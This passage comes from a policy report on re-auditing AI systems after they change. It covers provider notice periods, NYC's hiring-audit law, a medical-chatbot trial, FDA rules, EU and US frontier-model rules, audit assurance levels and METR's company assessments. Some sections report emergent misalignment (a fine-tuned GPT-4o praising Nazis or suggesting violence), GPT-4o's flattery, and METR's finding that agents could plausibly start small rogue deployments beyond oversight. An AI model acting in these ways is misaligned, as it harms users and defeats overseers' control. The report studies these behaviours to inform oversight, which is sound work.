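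The direction of a bias may be enough for a fund that wants to know only whether its tool is biased. To apply a rule with a numerical limit, somebody has to measure the size of the bias by testing the model in use.

### How much notice providers give

Customers could repeat an audit in time if they knew when a model was going to change. Facchini compared the public policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI with what had happened to the models in the study:

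| Company | Notice promised for regular models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1, which closes on 14 January 2027 |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Published only the date of removal for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available, until at least September 2027 |

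Promised notice ranges from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice their policies promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether either reason applied. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and the promised periods are in documentation that the companies can edit. Facchini coded these documents alone, with help from a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

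A customer only needs enough notice to test the replacement before switching, so a full year seems the wrong standard, although Facchini emphasises that no notice period covers one. In October, the 5,400 requests to Claude took little more than an hour. Two or three months would be plenty for a test like this, though perhaps not for a company that also has to hire an auditor and redesign its tool.

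Changes without a date are harder to handle. Some model names are aliases that providers redirect to newer models, and Mistral warns that this can affect users without notice. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It recorded the change in its changelog, but customers could not see it in the model's answers.

Pinned names offer more protection, but not complete protection. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Anthropic promises that its pinned models will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back one model, Fable 5, with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. A filter can change which requests get an answer, so the results of a refusal test done before July might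 no longer apply.

Facchini recommends that customers use pinned versions, record which model answered each request, and repeat the audit when a provider announces a change. The Claude result suggests they should also run a small test at regular intervals, because no announcement or new version name would have alerted them to that change.

### New York's one-year rule

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool that plays a decisive part in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

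The auditor has to compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is

> impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of White applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action if the ratio is low, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

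DeepSeek's results show how much a change of model could affect a measure like this. The impact ratio for founders from less prestigious universities was 0.89 with the old model and 0.63 with its successor. The law applies to hiring rather than start-up funding, and universities are not among the groups it covers, but the ratio is calculated the same way. If a vendor made a comparable switch a month after an employer's audit, the employer's ratio could fall from above the usual warning level to well below it, with 11 months left before the next audit.

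The rules for bias audits include the one-year limit but don't require a new audit when the tool changes. They also don't define when an updated tool counts as a new one and so needs its own audit before use.

The rules on data also make it harder to audit the current version of a system. An audit normally has to use records of real candidates, and an employer with enough of them is not allowed to rely on an audit that uses test data. Three years of records could combine the decisions of several versions, including some the vendor has retired. A test like Facchini's examines the current model directly, but it would not satisfy the law for an employer with enough real records. However, NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) allows employers to limit the records to a particular period if the audit explains why, so an employer could use only those produced by the current version.

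An employer may also rely on records pooled from several companies, provided it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The companies need not have hired for the same type of job, so a warehouse could use an audit based largely on applicants for office work, even though the tool may treat warehouse applicants quite differently.

The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for having the audit done. But most employers lease these tools, so they usually have no access to the model or its training data. *Null Compliance* notes that the auditors they hire usually have no such access either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

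### How the city has enforced it

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits on the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool does not count because staff give more weight to something else. Two employers could use the same software in slightly different ways, so that only one needs an audit.

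Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean that the tools treat groups similarly, or that employers with worse results chose not to publish them. A discrimination lawsuit could cost an employer much more than the fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The DCWP had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32.

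The DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Since then it has gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The DCWP has also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would let its staff ask whether an employer is still using the version the auditor examined.

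## General-purpose models used for medical advice

People use general-purpose chatbots for many things, including medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey finding that by 2024, one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month. Developers test their models on medical questions, and the models get nearly perfect scores on licensing exams. But an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, while a person at home has to work out which symptoms to mention and then decide what to do with the reply. A good exam result may therefore be a poor guide to how well the model helps that person.

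### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested the use of general-purpose models for medical advice in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two descriptions of a medical problem that might come up at home, from a cold to a brain haemorrhage. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

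Three doctors had revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups of participants each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 responses.

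The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model with a user: mentioned one in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone: chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse. In each of the three groups, at most 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and at most 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group did about as well on the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

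Even alone, the models were not especially good at choosing the level of care. Llama 3 was right less than half the time, and its users did not do significantly worse. The model-only test most clearly failed to predict users' results in naming conditions, where the models scored about 95% alone and their users scored below 35%.

### Where the information was lost

About half of that fall happened before the users had to choose an answer. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16. Users added symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

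The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Users then did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct.

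If users name only conditions that the model has mentioned, the result is roughly

> share of users who name a relevant condition = m × k

where m is the share of conversations in which the model mentions one, and k is the share of those in which the user keeps it. Here m is 0.69 and k is at most about 0.5. A perfect model would raise m to 1, but with the same k only half its users would name a relevant condition, about the same as the control group. To do much better than a search engine, a chatbot would also have to make the right suggestion easier to recognise, perhaps by offering fewer wrong ones.

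### Exam questions and simulated users

Bean and colleagues checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people. The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Real people leave out different symptoms, ask different questions and have different ideas about what is wrong, whereas the simulation was one model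 given the same text ten times. Telling GPT-4o to act as a patient also presumably did not remove the medical knowledge it had learned.

A developer could use simulated patients to find some of the harder scenarios, but not to estimate how many real people will get the right answer. For GPT-4o's users, the regression slope between simulated and real accuracy on the level of care was 0.33, with a margin of error of 0.25. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so real users did about 33 percentage points better on the scenarios that simulated users always got right than on those they always got wrong. For naming conditions, simulated and real accuracy showed no relationship for any of the three models.

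The trial's percentages are also out of date, since it used models from 2024 and far more capable ones have replaced them. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users will benefit. The participants also judged invented cases rather than their own symptoms, so they had less reason to be anxious or careful.

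### What developers measure

OpenAI released its own health benchmark, HealthBench, in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, and 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build it. According to TechRound, each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model's reply earns or loses points on a checklist that doctors wrote for that conversation.

Suppose the checklist for a message about chest pain gives 10 points for advising an emergency call and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtracts 8 for recommending rest. A reply that only advises the call gets 10 of 15 possible points, or 0.67. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1, which marks the replies, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

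This is a better test than an exam, because a model can get credit for noticing that information is missing. But the conversation stops at the model's reply, so nobody has to answer its question or act on its advice. HealthBench tests the model alone, and so do the results that OpenAI has reported since:

- In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on HealthBench than replies written by doctors.
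- In April 2026, OpenAI launched a free ChatGPT for American clinicians, along with a new benchmark, HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 beat doctors on it even when they had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.
- In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant, which anyone can use for free, came close to OpenAI's best models on a set of health tests, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

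These results are good evidence that the replies have improved and that non-paying users now get much better replies, but they do not show how often a person with chest pain goes on to call an ambulance.

### Trials with clinicians and patients

Medical training alone does not ensure that someone uses a model well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

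Korom and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result from a study conducted jointly with OpenAI, which covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant. The study tested the model together with its users. The assistant's design may explain much of the success, because it read notes that clinicians had already written, so they didn't have to think to ask it a question.

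Heinz and colleagues (2025) measured patients' health in a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built for mental health. Among 210 adults, depression scores fell by about 6 points in four weeks for those who used it, compared with less than 3 for those on a waiting list. But Therabot was fine-tuned for therapy and staff monitored its messages, so the trial doesn't show that an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot would have a similar effect. The trial also can't show whether Therabot works as well as other treatments, because it compared the chatbot with a waiting list.

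### Intended use

In the United States, whether the FDA reviews such a product depends mainly on its intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it. According to Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), the agency looks at how the maker describes the product in its labelling, instructions and marketing, not at the underlying technology.

Congress has excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

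- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

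The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA's transcript of a public meeting, an official confirmed that a tool based on a language model can also qualify if doctors can check its reasoning. Software for urgent decisions generally can't qualify, because the doctor has too little time to check.

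Software that gives medical recommendations to patients does not meet the third condition, so the FDA considers it a device, although it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk kinds. The same model could therefore be exempt in a reference tool for doctors but need authorisation in an app that promises to diagnose patients.

In November 2025, Law360 reported that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited people from using its products for medical advice or other advice that requires a professional licence. Many people use them for medical advice anyway. The concept of intended use works well when the maker's description of a product's use matches what customers do with it, as it usually does for a program that reads mammograms. A chatbot's maker can disclaim a use that it also tests for and knows to be common.

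Makers of wellness products must also be careful about their claims. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises them to avoid any feature that could imply diagnosis or medical management. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI to an over-the-counter product to give users personal wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

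### The FDA's position in 2026

By September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, and commercial chatbots remained outside its oversight, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA had given breakthrough status, which is not an authorisation, to a few generative AI tools, including two that draft reports on chest X-rays.

In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

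The range of possible questions and answers is too large to test in full, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first take a broad set of benchmark tests, and the maker would then confirm its performance in clinical conditions. The requirement most relevant to Bean and colleagues' findings is that the maker evaluate the "final user-facing device", not the underlying model alone, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. If "clinical conditions" included ordinary users, the testing could reveal failures like those in the Oxford trial.

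The paper also raises the question of how device makers should detect and respond to updates to a model that another company runs. The GPT-4o update illustrates this problem. Under one proposal, model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, and device makers could refer to it in their applications.

None of this is policy yet, since the FDA states in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that it had received hundreds of comments by early November. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper also leaves open which products count as devices. For someone who asks ChatGPT about a headache, whether ChatGPT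 counts as a device matters more than how strict the tests would be.

The gap between regulated and unregulated products has caused the most concern in mental health. At a meeting of FDA advisers in November 2025, experts worried that people were turning to unregulated chatbots for support, and one said that some of these chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists. According to Mondaq, the FDA stressed the need to distinguish clinician-supervised tools from those that treat patients autonomously. The agency plans to issue guidance on the clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

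A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts some digital health companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The discussion paper raises the similar question of whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if its maker monitored it closely afterwards. Such monitoring could reveal problems that no trial would, but the first patients would bear more of the risk.

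### Evidence for other users

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, call for evaluating how people and AI perform together, with results reported by subgroup, as well as testing the model itself. For a chatbot, the system f in the full claim set out earlier is the model together with its user, so a new group of users changes both the system and the population.

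All the participants in the Oxford trial spoke English. HealthBench covers 49 languages and can test whether a model writes good replies in Swahili, but not whether Swahili speakers describe their symptoms fully or understand the advice. British participants without a chatbot also had access to the NHS website. A chatbot that adds nothing to that site could still help people who have no comparable source in their own language.

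The trial included only adults, whom the team recruited online, so it is weak evidence about older people who rarely use a computer and no evidence about teenagers.

A nurse would probably describe a case to a chatbot more fully than most patients would, but studies of doctors suggest that they also fail to make full use of a model's advice. The FDA's guidance on software for clinicians recommends describing the validation data and any untested groups, so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their patients. Most of the public could not judge this, so the developer would have to test the model on those groups itself.

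Such tests need more people than the Oxford trial had. With 600 responses and a success rate of 44%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. For a subgroup with 60 responses, it is about 13 points, too wide to rule out a serious problem. A developer would need about 1,200 responses in each group to show that chatbot users over 75 choose the right level of care at most five percentage points less often than people of the same age without a chatbot. That sample size gives an 80% chance of showing this if the two groups do equally well, using a test with a 5% error rate. The developer would also need more scenarios, because adding people would not make up for having only ten, all of them common conditions.

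A large AI company can afford a trial like this. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, and collected the responses in eight weeks. Doctors' time and recruitment fees would add to that, but a developer could reuse the scenarios and scoring for each new model, provided it kept them out of the training data. A trial that follows people with real symptoms until they recover would cost far more and take longer, and the provider might replace the model before it finished.

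## Rules and proposals for reassessing frontier models after a change

After a developer changes a frontier model, someone has to decide whether the earlier safety assessment is still adequate. The EU and California have rules about this, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

A small change with a large effect is a good test of such rules. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis or suggested violence after it was trained on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. If someone did the same to a current frontier model, whether anyone had to reassess it would depend partly on whether the model's own developer or another company made the change.

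### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, while the EU has postponed those for high-risk systems. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model normally falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

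The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, however often its provider retrains it. A model that its provider retrains on insecure code is therefore still legally the same model, but the duty to assess systemic risks continues. The Commission expects ongoing checks, with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

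Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses the amount of computation:

> computation used for the modification > 1/3 × computation used to train the original model

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk.

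Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the rule in effect compares the amounts of data. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the 6,000 coding examples average 500 tokens each, the fine-tuning uses 3 million tokens, one five-millionth of the original amount. It would have to be about 1.7 million times larger to reach the threshold.

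The company would therefore almost certainly not become a provider, even though the model's behaviour had changed radically. The European Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, because the threshold is only indicative. But the Commission writes in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

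One of the Commission's reasons for the threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that providers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful, since two identical fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code gave different results.

A computation threshold is useful because a company can check before training whether a change will reach it. The rule also spares thousands of small companies from duties out of proportion to most of their changes. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

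It is less clear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a provider's API, because the customer supplies the data but the provider keeps the weights. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The provider might therefore be responsible for what its customers' training does to the model.

### Updating a safety report under the Code of Practice

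The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories should do when a model changes. Providers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties, although following it is not conclusive proof. A signatory assesses a model's systemic risks before release and reports the results to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report.

The grounds for updating the report include further training, access to new tools, and more computing power at the time of use. They also include a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents, and developments that undermine the external validity of the original tests. If the developer deliberately makes a model change that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

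These rules would cover the insecure-code model if its own developer made it and noticed the change in behaviour. To notice such changes, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, based for example on time, training computation or the number of users. A developer that ran these tests only after a certain amount of computation would miss this fine-tune. Testing at every release would be safer, but only if the tests covered the behaviour that had changed.

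Signatories to the Code must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. A model that suddenly suggests violence would probably raise concerns about loss of control. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 is harder to classify, because the Code defines manipulation in terms of strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour.

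Developers also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the current model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

### Relying on another model's assessment

The exemption for similarly safe models lets a developer reuse old evidence. The developer compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has found acceptable, and the Code sets three conditions for each risk:

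- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The developer knows of no other difference, including in behaviour or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

A model trained on insecure code could easily meet the benchmark condition, because the training worsens its behaviour without making it more capable. It should fail the third condition, but only if the developer knows about the new behaviour, and the usual test for emergent misalignment can miss it.

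The reference model must have completed the Code's risk assessment, unless it was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025. An older model can serve as a reference if the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model that skipped parts of the assessment does not seem to qualify. This restriction should limit the gradual decline that can occur when a medical device maker compares each update only with the last one.

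If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. The new model can apparently stay on the market during that time, even though its original justification no longer holds.

A similarly safe model also doesn't need outside testing. For other models, signatories have to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless they search for such evaluators and find none. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search.

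### California and New York let developers define a substantial change

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

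The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a change is substantial.

Whether the insecure-code model needs a new report therefore depends on how its developer defines a change that requires one. It doesn't need one if the definition covers only gains in capability, but it probably does if the definition also covers changes in how often the model behaves badly. Developers have a reason to choose a narrow definition, because a broad one means more reports and more chances to break the law by missing a report. Outsiders can at least read the definition and criticise it.

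Even a new report might not mention the change, because the required summaries concern catastrophic risks. AGORA's text limits these to serious harm to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer could assess those risks properly without publishing anything about a model's new tendency to praise Nazis.

A small company that fine-tunes somebody else's model seems to be outside the law altogether, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations.

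New York's law has the same trigger. The bill text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they decide that a change is substantial. A large developer that fails to publish a required report or doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

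New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If that power extends to defining a substantial change, the office could set one standard for all developers.

Both states also require large developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, normally every three months. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

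Neither law requires an independent audit. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that came before SB 53, included annual third-party audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Under both current laws, a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so nobody outside the company needs to have read the report before the release.

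### Four levels of assurance

A stricter system would need a way to describe how much an audit has established. Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors propose one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Some of them work at organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more audits being done.

They define four AI Assurance Levels. The level describes how confident auditors can be in their conclusion, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain:

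| Level | Work involved | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks on one system, mainly through its API | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take great skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
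| 2: moderate | Months of testing, interviews and repeating some of the company's own evaluations | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years with full access and extensive monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
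| 4: very high | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised hardware supply chains; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 3 is at least very difficult today, and level 4 appears infeasible. They think that, even with heavy investment, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

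At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5 seems to fit level 1, since METR relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist for facts it couldn't test.

The levels also differ in how well auditors can tell whether the model has changed. If a company secretly fine-tuned its model on insecure code a week after a level 1 audit, the auditor would have no way to know. Level 2 auditors check that the version they are testing is the one the company has deployed. This check would have been useful in November 2025, when OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the supposedly final version it had supplied. Brundage and colleagues expect only level 3 monitoring to be good enough that auditors are unlikely to miss a material change.

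### Matching reviews to the speed of change

Audits at a single fixed interval would check some things too often and others too rarely. A company's safety culture may hardly change in six months, while its engineers might change a filter several times in a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes three schedules:

| What changes | Examples | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Governance, security, plans for responding to incidents | Every six or twelve months |
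| Individual events | Training runs, further training, releases, serious incidents | When they happen |
| Live behaviour | API responses, system settings, patterns of use | Continuously and automatically |

Continuous checks are meant to catch changes that leave the weights alone, such as a new tool or a relaxed filter.

They would also have been the most likely of the three to catch the unannounced change in Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities, if the monitor included that test.

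An audit of one product also provides little information about the company's other systems, which may include research models, previews for partners and customised versions with weaker safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including their governance and computing hardware.

### When a certificate should lapse

Under the proposal, every certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system. It would also state which changes are large enough to require a new review. The company would warn the auditor about upcoming changes. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. A simpler version gives each certificate an expiry date.

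Other industries already have similar rules. In aviation, for example, an organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change must apply to amend its approval. But Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no consensus yet on which changes to an AI system should trigger recertification, or even on how large a change in capability has to be to trigger it.

The bias audit described earlier shows how much the choice matters. It measured the advantage of elite founders as an effect size, d, for five models in September and October 2026. Suppose each model had received a certificate in September that would lapse if d changed by more than a set amount:

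| Largest change allowed | Certificates that lapse within five weeks |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.20 | None |

The certificates for Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would lapse under the strictest limit even though neither model had changed significantly, while Claude's would remain valid under the loosest despite a significant change. For GPT-5.6 Sol, d differed by 0.15 between the two halves of a single run, so the model could exceed a limit of 0.10 on the day the auditor set it.

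A certificate with many conditions would lapse more often. If it had 50 independent conditions, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, it would lapse needlessly in about 39% of months. Auditors and customers might then start to ignore the warnings. Flagging a certificate for review instead of cancelling it reduces the damage from a false alarm, but each one still requires a review.

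Automatic lapsing also requires auditors to find out about the change. Reliable monitoring belongs to level 3, which hardly anyone can carry out yet, so an expiry date is more practical for now. But like New York's one-year rule for hiring tools, an expiry date can leave a certificate valid after the model it describes has changed.

### METR's assessments of whole companies

METR has already tried assessing companies instead of single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

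Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential facts METR could publish. METR then wrote a public report about the industry.

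METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to start one, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

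An assessment that covers a period of time partly avoids the problem of deciding which changes are substantial. METR examines the strongest models a company has during the period, whatever they are called and whether or not the company plans to release them. The conclusion applies only to that period, and METR expected the risk to increase substantially within months.

METR's website lists a further exercise from August to October 2026, about four and a half months after the previous one. At the growth rates METR had estimated in January, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.9 in that time. Half-yearly assessments can therefore leave a considerable gap, although the state laws' quarterly summaries of internal risks might partly fill it.

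In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes that developers work with it to produce and share evidence on three subjects. The first is alignment, including what incidents inside a company reveal about its models and whether training might hide worse problems. The second is control, meaning whether agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress.

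### Voluntary terms and dependence on companies

The companies could not veto the pilot's public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The companies kept a lot of control in other ways. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't know whether another company started and dropped out, perhaps because it disliked the findings. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details. METR reported such redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and said that some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note.

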